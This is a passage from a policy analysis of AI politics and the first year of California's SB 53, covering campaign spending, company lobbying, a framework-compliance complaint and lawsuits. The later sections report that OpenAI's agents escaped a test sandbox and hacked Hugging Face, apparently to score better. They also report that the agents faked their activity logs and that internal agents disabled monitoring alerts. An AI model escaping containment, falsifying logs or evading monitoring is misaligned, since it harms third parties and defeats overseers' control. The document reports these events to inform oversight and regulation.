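Leading the Future lost most of its competitive races. Its biggest loss was in South Carolina, where Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, was defending her seat in a state Trump had won by 18 points. A super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her behalf in the final weeks, according to Miller and colleagues. Her defeat is fairly good evidence that AI money can't save a candidate's seat in a very bad year for her party. It doesn't show that the money hurt her, since Republicans without it lost too.

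Its victories are even less informative, because most of its general election money went to candidates already expected to win. A group that backs 40 candidates in safe seats can claim 40 wins without changing any result. Public First's victories are uninformative for the same reason. The two networks fought each other in the primaries, then largely stayed out of the general election.

In the Montana race for the House, American Mission spent more than $500,000 supporting Aaron Flint, a Republican, while Guardrails Alliance, a new group that wants stricter AI rules, spent more than $1 million opposing him. Flint lost, but Democrats were winning seats across the country that year, so he might have lost without either group's spending.

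The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that in exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so some of these voters may have been concerned about data centres and had no opinion on whether AI developers should publish their tests for weapons risk. Data centres can raise electricity bills and use a lot of water, and Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed having one built nearby.

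Election results also can't show whether the money deterred anyone from sponsoring a bill. A change in the number of disclosure bills that legislators introduce in 2027 would be a better sign, though a wave of new Democratic legislators would make that hard to interpret too. Among sponsors who faced primaries in 2026, Bores lost in New York and Doug Fiefia won in Utah, but two cases are too few to show a pattern.

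### What the companies asked for in 2026

During these campaigns, the companies began to ask for more regulation. On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. A year earlier, it had asked the governor to exempt companies that had signed up to federal or European arrangements. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the law.

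The request followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to monitor unreleased models for serious incidents and protect their systems better throughout a model's development.

OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack but would apparently exclude a model that shut down another company's network without exposing any data, or one that stole secrets from its own developer. SB 53 also keeps incident reports confidential, so the public might learn nothing from the additional reports to state officials unless legislators changed that rule too.

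In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported two California bills on outside checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. A company could want both bills for commercial reasons, since a certificate might reassure customers and protect the company in court.

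On 29 September, executives from six technology companies, including Brockman for OpenAI, signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. According to Reuters, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to keep their AI tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. The accord covers some of the same subjects as the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, but state attorneys general cannot seek penalties from companies that break it.

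### The Brockmans' gift and OpenAI's position

By October, Leading the Future was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and several of the candidates it backs want less regulation or want Congress to override state AI laws. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of offering "lip service to regulation" while funding a group that opposes candidates who support regulation.

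OpenAI replied in a blog post that the Brockmans had given in a personal capacity, not for the company. This is formally correct, since the FEC filing lists the gifts under their own names. It is less convincing as an answer about influence, because a candidate who benefits from the money will know that it came from OpenAI's president, who also signed the White House accord for the company. Brockman wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation".

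Supporting Leading the Future is compatible with supporting mandatory national rules, because the group says it wants a national framework too. The conflict is over state laws. OpenAI backed the Illinois law and asked California to strengthen SB 53, while Leading the Future supports candidates such as Andy Barr, who ran for the Senate in Kentucky and wants a federal law that blocks state AI rules. If enough of those candidates won and passed such a law, it could cancel the state duties that OpenAI says it supports. Anthropic's spending is easier to reconcile with its stated position, because Public First Action opposes federal preemption and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called it "too blunt".

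### Why the companies changed

The July incident probably explains OpenAI's August request. Within about a month of the incident, the company asked for a change that would cover almost exactly what had happened to it, and that would put a new legal duty on OpenAI itself. But the incident can't explain OpenAI's broader shift towards state laws, which was already visible in its April testimony in Illinois.

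Public pressure had been growing for longer. In a Pew survey published before the campaign, 58% of American adults were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to look responsible. These pressures explain the accord well, because it let six companies promise safer conduct without accepting a legal penalty. They explain the request on SB 53 less well, because OpenAI could have satisfied most of the public with something less technical and less binding.

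The companies may also have decided that regulation was coming and that they would do better to help write it. OpenAI's narrow definition of an incident and its preference for consistent state laws fit this explanation. Anthropic's record also fits, although the company had less to change because it had supported disclosure since before SB 53 passed.

Letting companies help write a rule does not necessarily make it worse. In *AI titans influencing regulation* (Chalfant, 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security argues that governments know too little about AI to regulate it well without the industry's help. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI goes further, calling it a "dangerous fantasy" to keep AI's builders at a distance. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, accepts that officials should collect as much information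 as they can from companies, but thinks the companies should be subject to the rules and not write them.

Chilukuri's argument is also a reason to require disclosure. Legislators would need details of other incidents in training to judge what OpenAI's definition of a serious incident leaves out, and the companies hold most of those details.

The three explanations are compatible, and all three probably apply to OpenAI. The company would give stronger evidence of a change of mind by supporting a duty that it had not drafted and that could embarrass it, such as publishing incident reports that name the company. The Brockmans' reported decision to withhold their second $25 million is harder to interpret. They may have come to disagree with Leading the Future, or the gift may have become awkward for the president of a company that was asking for regulation.

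## What the first year of mandatory disclosure has shown

In its first eleven months, SB 53 added fairly little to what the public knows about dangerous AI models. Many large developers had published safety frameworks and system cards before the law required them, their new reports to the state are confidential, and the year's most serious known incident became public through other means. But the law did make each company's framework enforceable, and within six weeks a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating its own.

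### Frameworks and transparency reports

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit in 2024. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed all twelve against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process. The study came out in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so it describes the voluntary documents. Repeating it on the 2026 versions would be the most direct way to find out whether a legal duty makes companies more specific, but nobody seems to have done so.

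Anthropic wrote a new framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. OpenAI's critics hold it to its Preparedness Framework, which it adopted voluntarily. If more companies keep two documents, they could put their firmest promises in the voluntary one and only modest promises in the one the state can clearly enforce. Only a clause-by-clause comparison would show whether Anthropic's two documents differ in this way.

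Transparency reports look much like earlier disclosures, because companies can still use system cards. Plans for handling incidents may have changed more. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. Since January 2026, every large developer has had to publish how it identifies and responds to such incidents.

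Later grades don't isolate the law's effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports reviewers' grades for companies in six domains. Anthropic led in five, and OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with various outside testers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth overall, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. SB 53 probably covers both companies, so it can't explain why Meta improved while xAI got worse.

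### What the state has received

The best public evidence of how California has handled the new reports is a hearing on 10 August 2026, which CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) transcribes. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the state had opened a secure portal where developers and members of the public can file reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether any had arrived. Snow gave no number, but said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on that summer's incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold. He also said the office "can receive" quarterly summaries of internal risk, but did not say whether it had received any.

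Bauer-Kahan had said earlier in the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was "actually complying with SB 53". Her committee had helped to write the law, yet she had no easy way to check. California has no public list of the companies the law covers, because it doesn't require developers to register. Their filings are also confidential.

The law had been in force for seven months when Snow said the office was still setting up standard procedures for handling reports. Snow also said the office had briefed developers on their reporting duties after the July incidents. There is no official count of incidents yet because the first yearly summary for the legislature isn't due until 2027.

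### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its framework requires at that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes these as safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its true capabilities.

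The two sides disagreed about when the safeguards apply and what the model could do.

| Question | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards? | A high cybersecurity rating | A high rating "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods |
| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | OpenAI can't rule it out, because an earlier and less advanced model already led benchmarks for autonomous work | No, according to proxy tests and the company's own experts |
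| Did OpenAI follow its framework? | No | Yes |

OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in the system card released with the model, and conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had also subpoenaed, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. He said OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

SB 53 allowed OpenAI to change its framework, so it could easily have avoided this argument by openly adding the autonomy condition and explaining why. Because it called its explanation a clarification instead, its compliance now depends on whether the old wording can be read to include that condition.

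Nolan reports that OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, yet on the company's own reading, the safeguards depend on that ability. OpenAI's experts judged that the model lacks it, according to the system card, but outsiders can't examine how they reached that view.

The Midas Project could make its case because it could compare two public documents, OpenAI's framework and its system card. OpenAI had published both kinds of document before SB 53, so the group could have made much the same complaint in 2025, but it could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise. In 2026 it could allege that OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI answered that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

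The complaint was hard to resolve because OpenAI's framework was vague. If it had named the autonomy test and the score that triggers the safeguards, readers could have checked OpenAI's claim against the published results. That detail would also have made a violation easier to prove, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely. SB 53's good-faith exemption wouldn't settle the matter either, because it covers misleading statements, not failure to follow a framework.

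The attorney general's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026 it had not announced any action over the complaint.

### The Hugging Face incident and the four reporting categories

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. Hundreds of AI agents running on those models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to do better on the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, including one it had not released.

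Snow said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold, which is the state's public position. A spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither explained how the office had applied the statutory list, but most of the list is easy to check.

| Reportable event under SB 53 | The Hugging Face incident | Met? |
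|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to model weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or injury results | No known death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | An attack without human direction, but nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results | OpenAI lost control, but there were no known injuries | No |
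| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Each part is open to argument | Unclear |

In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined the deception category. It found it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because they might have just used every available means to finish their task, and no public evidence showed that they had hidden their actions.

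That evidence came in late August, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. The finding makes it much easier to argue that the models deceived their developer.

The incident also began during an evaluation. SB 53 excludes an evaluation only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, so Arnold and Llerena thought the exclusion arguably did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as expressly excluding this kind of test, but Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text.

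The last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena considered a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries far from mass casualties. Someone could respond that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight, and that the models had just carried out such an attack against a real company. The statute doesn't specify how large the increase must be or what baseline to measure it against.

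The state may therefore be right that OpenAI had no duty to report, but the question is less clear-cut than Snow's short answer suggested. He gave that answer about two weeks before METR published its findings, and his office has not said publicly whether it has reviewed the question since.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the incident, because it did not yet contain the condition about catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered it too. He was running for Congress at the time, so he had reason to emphasise the veto's consequences.

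Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that her company had found similar incidents of its own, including one that involved a model below the frontier threshold. SB 53's incident duties cover only frontier models, so they would not apply to such a model even if it injured someone. Guru suggested that legislators consider lowering the threshold.

### How the public found out anyway

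A report under SB 53 would have been confidential. OpenAI instead published its own account and let outside researchers investigate. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence that the voluntary system works, because Hugging Face had detected the attack and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own models were involved. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet after that. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack, OpenAI could have decided for itself whether to tell anyone.

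OpenAI also limited what the outside researchers could examine. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An outsider checking whether OpenAI had followed its framework would most want to know about those two subjects.

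OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for the same problem in its own models. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations, Guru told the hearing. Meta disclosed a similar incident, and Constantin reports that none of these events triggered SB 53. This episode is the year's best evidence for the supporters' belief that openness makes companies more careful, although it did not result from the law.

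In early October, OpenAI announced a discovery that may fit the deception category better. The company said that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this to escape oversight, OpenAI may have had to report it to the state. It may well have, but the confidentiality rules would keep the report from the public.

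### Enforcement under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta was already building an AI accountability programme in February 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident he opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September his office served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company.

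California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its controls. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

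Bonta has not explained why he chose older laws over SB 53, which bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires companies to follow their frameworks. But the older laws have practical advantages. They cover misleading statements about any subject, so he doesn't have to connect a break-in to the risk of mass deaths. They also let him ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines.

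The fines Bonta is seeking are much smaller, at $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might count violations differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

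The figure of 80 incidents is probably the most important new fact in the case, and it appears to have come from Bonta's inquiry, not from SB 53's reporting system. Bonta's office says the full scale of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered the office's "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

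Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other non-profits had brought their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Private groups can't seek SB 53's penalties, so this older law was their most practical way to sue. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists Tyler Whitmer of LASST, another group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, among the plaintiffs' lawyers.

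Newsom also responded by signing an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports. About two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that Bonta had sought a penalty under SB 53. He may be investigating privately, or he may have found no violation he could prove.

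### Detail, sorting and independent checks

Ziosi and her co-authors argued in November 2026 that California's early decisions about carrying out SB 53 would shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The open questions they listed included how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should sort the information it receives about incidents.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is a good reason for frameworks to give more detail about what triggers a safeguard. It is a weaker reason for them to lock in every test, because tests go out of date and companies would promise less if they could be fined for minor departures from their plans. A framework could instead state exactly which results require which safeguards, and let the company replace a test if it explains why the new one is at least as demanding. California's legislature would have to change the law to require this.

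Sorting reports by urgency will matter more if legislators widen the definition of an incident, as OpenAI has proposed. One company's 80 losses of control would be a lot of urgent reports for a small staff, and many may have been minor. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a brief notice at first, with a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem or if officials ask for one. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, so that the state could respond quickly to an attack on another company and look for patterns among the rest every few months.

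Arnold and Llerena also want companies to report theft of a model or loss of control before anyone is hurt. They would base the duty to report on whether officials would learn something new about the risks from an event. That test would cover the Hugging Face incident whether or not the agents had been deceptive. It would also leave companies less certain about what to report, so Arnold and Llerena want an agency to have the power to refine the categories.

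Independent checking, which Ziosi and her co-authors want California to strengthen, is the least developed part of the system. The METR investigation shows that outsiders can find important facts when a company lets them in, but that much depends on the company's terms. To find out whether a developer had followed its framework, a state would need investigators who could choose the dates and ask about the company's response. In California, only the attorney general's investigation has come close to that, and it began after another company had been attacked.

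### Exposure and paperwork

Supporters predicted that disclosure would expose weak practices. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex partly supports that prediction, because it drew attention to an unclear commitment and the lack of a reliable test for autonomy. It did not show that the model was unsafe, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. The company was rewriting its safety rules by August, but Constantin attributes that to the Hugging Face incident.

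Opponents predicted that the law would produce paperwork, and some critics who wanted a stronger law expected much the same. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (January 2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing frontier AI, on a four-level scale, and found only partial or vague alignment. It concluded that verified compliance is what matters, but the law provides "disclosure of intentions". The first year mostly fits that description. Scrutiny of the companies has so far depended on a watchdog's complaint and an attack that the victim made public, much as Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted.

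It is harder to say whether the confidential summaries are useful. At the August hearing, Snow said they "will assist" his staff in identifying patterns of risk, but he didn't mention any decision they had already informed. If officials never act on the summaries, the opponents will have been right at least about the duty to submit them.

Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which have disclosed more about their failures than most of their competitors. KQED pointed out in July that other developers' silence didn't mean their models had never escaped a test, and Meta's disclosure soon confirmed this. The European code of practice was also in effect, so any improvement in frameworks or system cards in 2026 might be due as much to the code as to SB 53. The Hugging Face incident also changed what companies, legislators and prosecutors did for the rest of the year, which makes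 it hard to tell how SB 53 would have worked without it.

Even California's first official count of incidents will be hard to interpret. A count of zero could mean that no model did anything reportable, that companies read the definition narrowly, or that some ignored it. A high count could come from the most careful company, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more to report.
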